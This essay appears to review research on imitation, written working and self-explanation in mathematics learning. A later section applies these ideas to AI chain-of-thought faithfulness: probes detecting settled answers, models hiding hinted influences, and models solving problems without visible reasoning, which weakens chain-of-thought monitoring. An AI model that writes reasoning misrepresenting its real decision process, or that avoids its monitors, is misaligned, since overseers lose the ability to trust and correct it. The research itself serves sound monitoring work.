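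Research on worked examples by John Sweller and others provides a stronger argument for imitation. Beginners searching for a method use up much of their limited working memory, which leaves little for noticing why the method works. A worked example frees that capacity. The Umeå experiments don't refute this, because the formula came with every question and students could answer without studying the example. That differs from a teacher explaining an example and removing it before setting a problem. The Umeå researchers recommend using worked examples alongside tasks in which students have to find the method.

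Adding an explanation to a formula doesn't seem to be enough. Lithner describes an experiment with 104 students in which experienced teachers wrote explanations of why each formula worked. Students who practised with these explanations did no better on a later test than students who practised with the formulas alone. Lithner suggests that the explanations might help if teachers made sure students actively used them.

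Lithner objects to how far ready-made methods dominate textbooks and lessons, not to algorithms themselves or even to learning some of them by rote. Nobody can work out every piece of mathematics from the beginning, and knowing that 7 × 9 = 63 leaves more attention for the rest of a problem.

Lavie, Steiner and Sfard (2019) defend imitation more directly, as a normal first stage of learning. They argue that a learner first performs a routine as a ritual, because other people do it, and only later uses it to get results that matter to her. The 17 mimics in Ms Duo's class had only just seen the method, so on this view they may have been ordinary beginners. Six classmates could already reason with it, but most of them said that they knew the pieces beforehand and that the examples had only combined them in a new way.

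### Telling a stage from a dead end

A teacher can't tell from a copied solution whether the student will eventually understand the method. To find out, the teacher has to change the conditions of the task or assess the student again later.

The simplest test is to take away the example, wait a week, and set a similar problem. This shows whether the student depends on having something to copy, but she can still pass by memorising the procedure. A transfer task is more demanding. Skemp's boy would pass a delayed test on multiplying decimals and fail as soon as he had to divide them. But a student who fails a transfer task may still be at an early stage, so the teacher needs to try another one after more lessons. If the student keeps improving on the practised problems but not on the transfer tasks, imitation is probably no longer leading to understanding.

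Teachers can also check how a student deals with a mistake, since Skemp's visitor with a map can recover from a wrong turn more easily than the one with a memorised route. They might give the student a half-finished solution that contains a wrong line and ask her to continue. A student who is only following the pattern of an example has little reason to notice the error. Skemp thought that talking with a pupil was almost certainly the best way to find out how she understands a method, although he admitted that a teacher with more than 30 pupils may not have time.

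Three of the twelve students who had relied on their notes copied from them and then solved questions the notes didn't cover. This is the clearest evidence here that mimicking can be a stage on the way to understanding. The sample is tiny and based on what the students said. It also covers only one assignment, so some of the other nine may have caught up later.

Benny's approach seems much less likely to lead to understanding. Erlwanger visited him twice a week for eight weeks to teach him decimals and fractions with an emphasis on understanding, and by the end Benny seemed to know what he was doing. Five weeks later, he could correctly write 29/10 as 2.9, but he said that 4/11 had no decimal form because "You can only work with 10." He again answered that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07, but said that 3/10 + 4/10 was 0.7. He saw no contradiction because one question used decimals and the other didn't.

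Practical work made more of an impression on Benny. He had measured himself at 157.5 cm and a friend at 145.5 cm, and he knew that their combined height was 303.0 cm, but his rule for adding decimals gave 30.30. Erlwanger reports that Benny seemed determined to find an explanation. When his answer differed from the answer key, he could assume that the key gave the same number in another form, but he couldn't explain away a measurement in the same way.

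## Whether writing out reasons reports a student's thinking or changes it

Erlwanger discovered Benny's false rules by asking how he got his answers, and teachers hope to make similar discoveries by reading students' written working. Working can report a student's thinking by showing how the student got the answer. It can also aid that thinking by holding intermediate results so that the student doesn't have to remember them, and it can cause learning that makes the student better at later problems.

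Written steps can help a student reach an answer, show how the student reached it, or teach the student something, and the same lines may do only some of these. Suppose three students have to multiply 17 by 45. Ines writes 7 × 45 = 315 and 10 × 45 = 450, then adds them to get 765. She needs the lines and they show what she did, but if she has done hundreds of these problems, she probably learns nothing from them. Tom works out 17 × 50 = 850 in his head, subtracts 17 × 5 = 85, and then writes out Ines's method because the teacher requires it. His lines didn't help him and don't show what he did. Aisha gets 765 from a calculator, and her teacher asks why the 1 in 17 contributes 450 and not 45. She works out that the 1 stands for ten and writes that down. Her explanation doesn't show how she got the answer, but she may be the only one of the three who learned anything.

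The evidence that written working helps people think is fairly simple. Hitch (1978) found that people do better at arithmetic when they have a written record of the problem, because they have less to hold in memory. It is harder to establish when written working reports a student's thinking well and when it causes learning, and the conditions that allow one tend to interfere with the other.

### Speaking thoughts and explaining them

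Psychologists distrusted people's reports of their own thinking for much of the twentieth century. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that whether a report deserves trust depends on what the researcher asks for. They assumed that people can directly report only what is in short-term memory, which has room for perhaps four items that a person is attending to or has just attended to. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 holds 315 (7 × 45) in memory for a moment and can say it aloud, but someone adding 3 and 4 just remembers 7 and has no intermediate step to report.

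Practice has the same effect on longer calculations. The steps become automatic and no longer pass through short-term memory, so the person works faster but is less able to describe the steps. An expert's short solution may therefore be a complete report of what they had in mind. If a marker insists on the omitted steps, the expert has to reconstruct them.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbal report:

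- At Level 1, people say words or numbers that are already in their minds in that form.
- At Level 2, they put something into words that wasn't in words before, such as an image of a puzzle piece moving.
- At Level 3, they do some further thinking in order to speak, for instance by picking out one kind of thought or giving a reason for what they did.

They predict that Level 1 reports leave the thinking unchanged and that Level 2 reports may slow it. Level 3 reports are likely to change it, because giving a reason usually requires people to attend to something they would otherwise have ignored.

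The experiments they review mostly fit. Karpf (1973) had 40 people think aloud while working out which feature, such as size or colour, distinguished pairs of letters. They solved about as many problems as 20 people who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. In another comparison, seven people who thought aloud while searching for logic proofs tried much the same routes, including dead ends, as 64 who worked silently.

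Asking people for reasons can change how well they solve a problem. Gagné and Smith (1962) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks from peg to peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Some players had to give a reason for every move while they practised with two to five disks. They needed fewer moves than the others and did much better on a six-disk puzzle afterwards. Wilder and Harvey (1971) repeated the experiment with a group who had to state their reasons silently. That group used as few moves as the group who spoke, and neither took longer than players who gave no reasons. So players seem to have benefited from finding a reason for each move, whether or not they said it aloud.

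A later meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) covered 94 studies. According to Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, it found that thinking aloud alone didn't affect performance on average, but instructions to give further information, such as explanations, improved it.

Thinking aloud does sometimes change how well people perform. In one experiment, older adults who thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on a test of visual patterns, though younger adults didn't and nobody has explained why. Some studies have found that talking makes people worse at recognising faces and at solving problems that depend on sudden insight. Double and Birney found that even rating their confidence after each puzzle affected older adults' performance, helping those who were confident in their reasoning and hurting those who weren't.

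A teacher who writes "justify each step" on an exam is asking for a Level 3 report. If students find the reasons as they go, the instruction may improve their thinking, and the page may be a fair record of that improved thinking. But the page is a worse guide to how they would solve the problem when nobody asks for reasons. If they add the reasons after finishing, as Tom did, the reasons can't have affected the answer. A teacher who wanted an undisturbed record would ask students to jot down whatever came to mind and explain nothing, but people who merely say how they solved a problem typically learn little from saying it.

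### Questions that suggest their own answers

Ericsson and Simon compare two ways of finding out whether someone used a particular subgoal. A researcher can ask "Did you use X as a subgoal?" and hear "yes", or let the person talk and hear them mention X unprompted. The mention is much better evidence, since people can say "yes" without remembering anything about what they did. They can also infer from the question what the researcher is looking for.

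Mark schemes also raise Mason's didactic tension. A student who writes "energy is conserved here" on a blank page gives better evidence of having thought about energy than one who fills in a line labelled "Principle used". The blank page avoids the tension, but it leaves some students unaware that the marker wants a principle.

Reports also become less accurate as more time passes after the event. Ericsson and Simon cite Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who found that people explaining their own behaviour afterwards were no better than observers at identifying what had influenced it. They suggest that people who can't remember a process infer it instead, often from general knowledge of how such tasks should be done. Students may do the same when they explain their work afterwards, since they know a good deal about how they should solve equations.

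Research on simple arithmetic has tested reports of this kind more closely. Some adults remember that 9 + 6 is 15, while others work out 10 + 6 − 1. Researchers usually tell them apart by asking, after each sum, how they got the answer. *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults* (Metcalfe, 2010) notes that, based on such reports, Canadian university students use a procedure for up to 40% of basic additions.

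Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) challenged the method by showing that these reports depend heavily on the instructions. *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects* describes the bias as a systematic shift towards reporting direct remembering more or less often. The instructions might change only how people describe what they did, which would make the reports false. Or people might switch to the method the instructions favoured, in which case the reports would be true, but the experimenter would have changed how people worked. A teacher who praises one method for a month and then sees it in every exercise book faces the same two possibilities.

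Thevenot and colleagues tried to replace self-reports with a more objective measure. After each sum, they showed participants a number and asked whether it had been part of the problem. They reasoned that people who had broken up the numbers and rearranged them would have a cluttered memory and respond more slowly. Metcalfe tested this by sometimes asking instead whether the number was odd or even, which requires no memory of the sum.

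| Question after the problem | Extra time after a large addition, compared with a large number comparison |
|---|---|
| Was this number in the problem? | 390 milliseconds |
| Is this number odd or even? | 162 milliseconds |

People were slower at the odd-or-even question too, so much of the delay probably came from switching away from a hard task. In two further experiments, the memory test also found no difference between addition and multiplication. But people report using procedures much more for addition, and evidence from brain damage supports their reports. Damage to language areas can impair multiplication, which relies mainly on remembered facts, while leaving addition relatively intact. On this point, asking people worked better than the objective test. Thevenot and colleagues have some evidence in the other direction. On subtraction problems, their test separated strong and weak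 calculators, while the self-reports didn't.

Children can report their methods reasonably well too. *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use* compared 106 Dutch pupils' accounts of their methods with their speed, accuracy and errors, and found that the accounts largely fitted the patterns known from earlier research. But the conditions were favourable, since the calculations took seconds, the pupils described them straight afterwards, and no mark depended on the description. Reporting after every problem also disrupts people with weak arithmetic more than fluent ones, so it may most change the performance of the students a teacher most wants to diagnose.

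### Explaining in order to learn

Education researchers have mostly studied explanation as a cause of learning. Self-explanation means explaining new material to oneself by making inferences that go beyond what the text or example states. Chi and colleagues (1989) observed that students who did more of it while studying learned more. That could be because explaining helps, or because students who already understand the material find it easier to explain.

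Chi and colleagues (1994) therefore had some eighth-grade students explain each line of a text about the circulatory system after reading it, while others read each line twice. The students who explained learned more, but they spent almost twice as long on the text, roughly an extra hour.

Many similar experiments followed. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) summarizes a meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues (2018), which combined 69 comparisons with a total of 5,917 participants. Prompts to self-explain raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who received prompts did better than about 71% of those who didn't. The effect varied with what students were prompted to do.

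| What the prompt asked students to do | Average effect (standard deviations) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Define or elaborate a named concept | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain a part of the material | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify someone else's choice | 0.43 | 8 |
| Justify their own choice | 0.42 | 20 |
| Comment on their own planning or performance | 0.19 | 3 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant. Still, "justify their own choice" is the closest match to requiring students to show their work, and its effect is about half that of asking about a concept.

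Part of the benefit comes from having an explanation at all, whoever produces it. Students who explained had an advantage of 0.67 over students who got no explanation, but 0.35 over students who got one from the teacher or the software. Extra time may also account for some of the benefit. The effect was 0.41 when both groups spent about the same time and 0.72 when the explainers took longer, though this difference could be due to chance.

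In mathematics the effects are smaller. Immediately after a lesson, prompts raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations on practised procedures, 0.33 on concepts and 0.46 on transfer tasks. The gain on transfer tasks is encouraging because students who have only mimicked a procedure tend to fail them. After a week to a month, the effect on transfer tasks was still 0.32, but the effects on procedures and concepts were close to zero. Only nine experiments tested students after a delay, and only seven took place in anything like a normal class.

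### When prompts fail

Several experiments have tested the effect of asking primary-school children to explain answers to problems such as 5 + 3 + 7 = 5 + __. Many children think the equals sign means "get the total", so they answer 15 or 20 instead of 10. In an experiment by Rittle-Johnson (2006), some children had to say how and why a given answer was right and another was wrong. They did better than the other children on both familiar and new types of problem, and the advantage lasted two weeks. But they scored no better on a separate test of what the equals sign means, and their explanations mostly described a procedure or were very vague.

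When Matthews and Rittle-Johnson (2009) first taught children what the equals sign means, prompts to explain added nothing. The lesson had presumably supplied the inferences that the children would otherwise have had to make. *Is self-explanation worth the time* (McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, 2012) compared such prompts with spending the same time on more problems. The children who explained had only a modest advantage, and only on some parts of the test.

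Prompts can also direct students' attention to the wrong things. In experiments on probability and tax law, prompts about principles improved students' grasp of the principles but made them worse at the procedures. The tax law students had also done fewer calculations while learning. In another study, prompts about procedures had the reverse effect, and students understood the concepts less well.

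Worked examples may not need prompts to self-explain. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* found that students gained less from examples when the lesson also included these prompts. A plausible reason is that examples already help a lot on their own, and a student composing an explanation has less attention left for reading the example. A comparison between studies can't confirm this.

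Students tend to gain more conceptual knowledge when they get help with the explanation, either through training beforehand or by completing a partly written one. This help makes them more likely to state a relevant principle. Like the line labelled "Principle used", it also makes their written work a worse report of their thinking, because they may state a principle they would not have thought of on their own.

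### Explaining one's own answer

In most of these experiments, students explain a solution they know is correct, whereas under show-your-work grading they explain their own, which may be wrong. Siegler (1995) compared the two with five-year-olds. Some children tried each problem and then explained the correct solution. Others explained their own solution before finding out whether it was right. The children who explained the correct solution went on to solve substantially more problems, while those who explained their own did no better than children who explained nothing. In two other studies that made this comparison, explaining correct material also worked better.

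This is probably because children who justify a wrong answer practise the wrong idea, as Benny may have done. It seriously limits the claim that required working teaches students to reason. The experiments support that claim best when students explain correct solutions, or explain why a common mistake is wrong. Marking can help if the student gets the page back, finds the error and explains it, but the learning then comes from the correction.

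Explaining to an audience can help children learn. Rittle-Johnson, Saylor and Swygert (2008) had four- and five-year-olds explain correct examples to their mothers, explain them to themselves, or just repeat them. Those who explained to their mothers gave better explanations and did best on new problems afterwards. People tend to be more explicit with a listener who might not follow. A marker already knows the answer and awards points, so students have much less reason to make themselves clear and more reason to sound right.

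### Right answers with wrong reasons

Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is correct but the method isn't, since crossing out the threes in 13/39 would give 1/9 instead of 1/3. A two-part question that asks for the answer and then the reason can catch this. If each part has four options, a student who guesses has a 1 in 4 chance of getting the answer right but only a 1 in 16 chance of getting both right.

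Two-part questions are better at catching guesses than at catching false methods. A student who crossed out the sixes may recognise "divide the top and bottom by 16" as the respectable choice in the list of reasons, and get full marks for a reason they didn't use. Another student may have divided correctly but misread the options. The measured rate of right answers with wrong reasons could therefore be too high or too low, and a second fraction such as 13/39 would be a useful check on it.

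"Show that" questions go further by printing the answer and asking only for the working. For example, a paper might ask students to show that (*n* + 3)² − (*n* − 1)² = 8*n* + 8. A common slip is to subtract only the first term of the second bracket:

*n*² + 6*n* + 9 − *n*² − 2*n* + 1 = 4*n* + 10

Because the question gives the target, the student knows that something is wrong. One student sees that the minus sign applies to the whole bracket and corrects the line to *n*² + 6*n* + 9 − *n*² + 2*n* − 1, which equals 8*n* + 8. Another leaves the mistake and writes "= 8*n* + 8" underneath, which a careful marker will catch. A third changes signs until the answer comes out right, without knowing why those signs are correct, and hands in the same page as the first student.

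That page is a valid proof whoever wrote it. Working backwards from the result is also fine, as long as every step holds in the forward direction. But some steps don't reverse. For example, squaring both sides of −1 = 1 gives 1 = 1, which is true but doesn't prove that −1 = 1.

A teacher who wants to know whether the third student can expand brackets could set the same expression without printing 8*n* + 8. The student would then have no answer to adjust the signs to match. But the first student would also lose the printed answer, which was the only thing that revealed the slip.

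## Performative reasoning measured in AI models

Several groups of researchers have estimated how much of its chain of thought a model writes after it has settled on an answer, as Marta wrote her equation after settling on hers. They either read the model's internal activations as it writes or stop it partway.

### Three ways to detect a settled answer

Boppana and colleagues studied two large reasoning models with public weights, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions with four options. One set of questions, MMLU-Redux, covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. The other, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps. The researchers let each model write its full chain of thought and its answer. They then went back to earlier points in the text and tried to predict that answer in three ways:

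- They trained a probe on the activations from the text so far, using the model's eventual answer as the label. They cut the training examples at random points so that the probe would work both early and late in a chain of thought.
- They forced an answer. They cut off the chain of thought, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening of an answer, and compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D.
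- They gave the question and the text so far to a reader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which option the first model would choose. They told the reader not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

Accuracy here means predicting the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The probe is far too simple to answer the questions itself, so when it predicts correctly, the information must already be in the activations. The best probe for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 88% accuracy on MMLU across all positions in the text. A simpler probe that used one token at a time reached only 32%, so the answer doesn't seem to be encoded in every token.

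### How far the text lags behind

Boppana and colleagues define performativity as the gap in accuracy between the reader and either the probe or forced answering. Suppose the probe correctly predicts 85% of final answers a tenth of the way through the reasoning, while the reader predicts 30%. The activations then contain a lot of information about the answer that isn't yet in the text.

To sum up whole chains of thought in one number, they compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose.

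| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answering compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures are differences in slope, so 0.417 doesn't mean 41.7% of the text was performative. If the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over a chain of thought while the reader's rises from 40% to 95%, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.55 and the difference is 0.40. If the reader's accuracy instead rises only from 40% to 55%, the difference is zero, although the reader stays 40 points behind throughout. The near-zero figure for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means the reader and the probe gained accuracy at about the same rate, though the probe was still somewhat ahead.

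The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, whose figure on the hard questions is still about half its figure on the easy ones. A measurement problem could explain part of the weaker contrast. The researchers trained their probes on MMLU and used them unchanged on GPQA-Diamond, where the GPT-OSS probe was right only 51% of the time, compared with 68% for the DeepSeek-R1 probe. But forced answering, which needs no training, gives a similar result, so a poor probe can't be the whole explanation.

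Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU questions on smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters (the original has 671 billion). For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the text. For the largest, the probe did well from the beginning. A small model may need to work through the lines, as Hanne did, to answer a question that the large model answers from memory, as Marta did with the rectangle.

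### Changes of mind and stopping early

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider", which may just be a habit that training reinforced. To check, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation on MMLU. In the 215 of 522 responses where the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish, Gemini marked about 20 steps per 1,000, compared with 45 in the rest. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern, with 53 and 96.

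If the turns were pure habit, we would expect similar rates in both groups, so the difference is decent evidence that turns usually accompany real uncertainty. But the confident responses still had nearly half as many turns as the other group, so the rates don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

The timing is also unclear. When the probe's leading answer shifted by at least 20 percentage points on an MMLU question, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely as usual to reconsider in writing within the next ten steps. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the written reconsideration seemed to come before the internal shift. The results also varied considerably with the length of the window. A "wait" is therefore a sign that the response as a whole is probably uncertain, but not that the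 model is changing its answer at that moment.

A developer can also stop the model as soon as the probe's confidence reaches 95% and use the probe's answer.

| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Share of usual accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 68% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 61% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 26% | 98.2% |

These figures come from a summary that Boppana and colleagues published with the paper. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. By either set of figures, on the easy questions DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of its text after the point where it could have stopped with little loss of accuracy.

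### What the remaining text might be for

Stopping early still lowered accuracy on MMLU, by about 3% for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5% for GPT-OSS. Some of that loss may come from the probe misreading answers, but in other cases the model would probably have gone on to find a mistake, as it did with the Python question. We don't usually call it a performance when a student checks ten correct answers and changes none of them. Boppana and colleagues accept that if only accuracy matters, a model may be right to continue after it is confident, and they say they don't mean to accuse models of deception.

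Forced answering has a similar weakness, because the answer a model gives when made to answer early may be only a good guess. A student who guesses B when the teacher calls on her, and later writes B, hadn't necessarily settled on it when she guessed. The probe's confidence helps, since Boppana and colleagues found that it closely matched how often forced answers were right. But when the probe is 80% confident, the model still has plenty to work out.

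The size of the gap also depends on the reader's instructions. A cautious reader that may reply "N/A" will lag behind a probe that has to name an option at every point, even if the text hints at which answer the model will choose. Boppana and colleagues' rule was sensible, because without it Gemini could answer many general-knowledge questions itself and match DeepSeek-R1's choice without reading its reasoning. But it means their gap measures what the text openly commits to, and a reader more willing to guess would probably find a smaller one.

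Multiple-choice recall is also one of the easiest places to find performative reasoning. The answer is one of four letters, and the model may recognise it as soon as it reads the options. A proof or a long programming task has no list of options to choose from, and an agent may have decided what to do but still need to work out how. The MMLU figures provide little evidence about tasks like these, which are the ones developers most want to monitor.

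### Nine models, one step at a time

In a second study, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on seven sets of questions. At the end of each reasoning step, they applied the model's own output layer to its internal activations to get the probability it gave the correct answer. They counted the model as committed if that probability was above 30%, then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. They called a step aligned if the model had committed and the answer had appeared, or if neither had happened.

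On average, 61.9% of steps were aligned. The type of question made much more difference than the model.

| Questions | Lowest of nine models | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (planning) | 4% | 37% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 13% | 92% | 52% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 53% | 74% | 61% |
| PrOntoQA (symbolic logic) | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Logical deduction | 49% | 87% | 72% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 51% | 90% | 75% |
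| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 70% | 81% | 78% |

The high and consistent scores on GPQA-Diamond fit Boppana and colleagues' finding that text and activations move together on hard science questions. On MMLU-Pro, three models from the same family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, scored 90%, 19% and 90%. There is no obvious reason why the 14-billion-parameter model would reason so differently, so the measure may be picking up something else, such as how each model words its answers.

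There are other reasons to be cautious about the 61.9% figure. Two unrelated yes-or-no labels can agree half the time by chance, so the figure doesn't mean that 62% of the reasoning was honest. Both labels refer to the correct answer, so a model that settled at once on a wrong answer and never mentioned the right one would count as perfectly aligned. ProsQA questions offer two candidate answers, so a model evenly split between them would pass the 30% threshold and count as committed. Li and colleagues got similar results with thresholds from 10% to 50%, but even 50% is only the probability that an evenly split model would give each answer.

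Of the mismatches the software flagged, 58% were steps in which the text continued after the model's commitment had stabilised. The researchers call these confabulated steps, but they say the label refers only to timing and that the steps may still do some useful computation. In a sample of 314 responses, the committed answer never changed during such a step, but this finding has limited value because the researchers had defined the steps by that lack of change.

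They also found that chains of thought tended to raise accuracy most where alignment was weakest, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and question set. This is weak evidence against the idea that models reason more openly when they need the text, because much of the correlation comes from the planning questions and a rank-based version wasn't statistically significant. Text can also help a model reach an answer without showing when the model reached it.

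### Deleting and replacing steps

Activations show what information a model has, but researchers have to change the written reasoning to learn whether the answer depends on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and replaced the text with filler, then checked whether the answer changed. The model relied heavily on its written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger models tended to rely on it less.

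Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study in which researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley examined large open reasoning models. On mathematics questions, 30% to 60% of the steps had little effect on the answer, and the models did almost as well with half the steps removed.

Deleting a single step can understate its usefulness. If a model works out that four boxes of 250 make 1,000 and later repeats the figure, a researcher can delete either line without changing the answer, but not both. Removing many steps together, as in the 2025 study, partly solves this problem. Deletion can also overstate a step's usefulness, because the model may go wrong when the altered text is unlike anything it would write, rather than because it needed the missing line.

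Li and colleagues used both methods on their confabulated steps. Replacing the text of those steps lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more. This is evidence against the steps being useful checks, but it doesn't rule that out, because a check that corrects one answer in 500 would be hard to detect in average accuracy.

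Cutting the chain of thought at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. The researchers consider this their cleanest causal evidence. But confabulated steps may come later than average, because a model usually has to write something before it settles on an answer, and a later cut leaves more of the reasoning in place. The replacement test therefore seems more convincing.

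### Planting a hint

Hint studies instead test whether a model's written reasoning mentions an influence that the researchers know about. This is like letting a student see a neighbour's paper and then reading the student's working. In an early study, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models a prompt in which the right answer to every example question was A. The models then chose A more often on the new question, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

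Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave reasoning models questions with and without hints, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both acknowledged hints less often on GPQA-Diamond than on MMLU.

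So models mentioned hints less often on hard questions, while Boppana and colleagues found that the text was a better guide to the model's current answer on such questions. These results are compatible, because a reader may be able to follow a derivation towards B without learning that a remark in the prompt made B attractive. As with Hanne's glance at Dev's page, omitting a hint doesn't make the whole derivation performative.

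The simplest hints give the answer away, so a model can use them without mentioning them. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the evaluation group METR (2025) made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to do some work to benefit from them. The models then nearly always showed that work in their chain of thought. This is the best evidence that a chain of thought is informative when the task can't be done without it, though it covers only one kind of influence.

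### Mumbling or working memory

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, whose group ran the maze experiment, thinks researchers should stop treating these texts as records of thought. In his view, a reasoning model does something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls approximate retrieval. He thinks the tokens it writes make it more likely to retrieve a good answer, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory, and that their meaning may be incidental. Quanta Magazine reports some support for this in a 2024 finding by New York University researchers that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Kambhampati's group has also found that a model can learn a formal task from irrelevant traces.

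Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view, that the model "is reasoning like a human would". He says that the best-known negative results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. As evidence he cites the chain of thought from an OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026. But OpenAI released only a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another model. Outsiders can use it to judge the mathematics, but not whether the original text reads like reasoning.

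Korbak and colleagues consider the chain of thought an imperfect and possibly fragile source of information, but worth using because models need to write down intermediate results when a calculation is long enough. OpenAI's tests gave this view some support in December 2025, finding that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and more so when they thought for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it catches by the share of acceptable behaviour it correctly passes, so a monitor that catches 90% and passes 80% scores 0.72.

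The GPQA-Diamond result is difficult to reconcile with the strongest form of Kambhampati's view. A reader who took DeepSeek-R1's words at face value improved at almost the same rate as a probe with access to its activations, which shouldn't happen if the words are incidental. Kambhampati could reply that the reader was instructed to look for phrases such as "this must be it", which can reveal the answer a model favours even if the written steps aren't the reason for it. But a monitor could still learn something useful from the text, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. They differ mostly on whether the steps contribute to the answer in the way they appear to, and the deletion studies suggest that some do and many don't.

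### Problems solved without visible reasoning

If models write performatively on questions that are easy for them, performative reasoning should increase as more questions become easy. One way to track this is to test how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any working, as the UK AI Security Institute did with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

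*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar figure with a wider range of tasks. It estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people between 15 and 40 minutes, although 8 minutes or an hour is also possible because Astra scored near the top of what the tests could measure. Using data up to April 2026, the same forecasters had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Taylor and colleagues also write that some properties that make models monitorable have weakened faster than they expected.

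Some of this improvement seems to come from better basic training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when they have lower perplexity, meaning they predict unseen text more accurately. Some changes in architecture also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) notes that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which can pass information through the same layers more than once. If so, this weakens the argument that a model must write down its intermediate results because it runs out of layers. As we would expect from such a design, Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need many steps in sequence, such as following a chain of references from one entry to the next.

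A model that can solve a problem without writing may still use its writing when it has the chance. Ines could probably multiply 17 by 45 in her head, but when she writes the lines, she uses them. For this reason, OpenAI treats reasoning without a chain of thought as an imperfect proxy for monitorability. The time a person needs to solve a problem is also a rough guide, since a student may spend 40 minutes on a problem because of tedious algebra that a model has largely memorised.

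Still, many questions that were hard for older models are probably easy for current ones. GPQA-Diamond was difficult enough for DeepSeek-R1 that the answer appeared in its text and its activations at the same time. Astra may well reach many of those answers as quickly as DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers on MMLU. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the comparison of probe and reader on current models, using questions too hard for the models to answer without writing out their reasoning.

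## Models that learn the form of reasoning from examples

Owen learned to write equations about rectangles by copying a worked example. Developers similarly train many language models to write long chains of thought by giving them examples written by people or other models. Such a model might learn only the form of the reasoning, as Owen did, or it might learn the method behind it.

### Predicting someone else's working

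The usual technique is supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects questions with complete written solutions, called reasoning traces, often generated by a stronger model. The model receives a question and part of its trace, then predicts the next token. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the penalty on each token, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the trace's next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total penalty.

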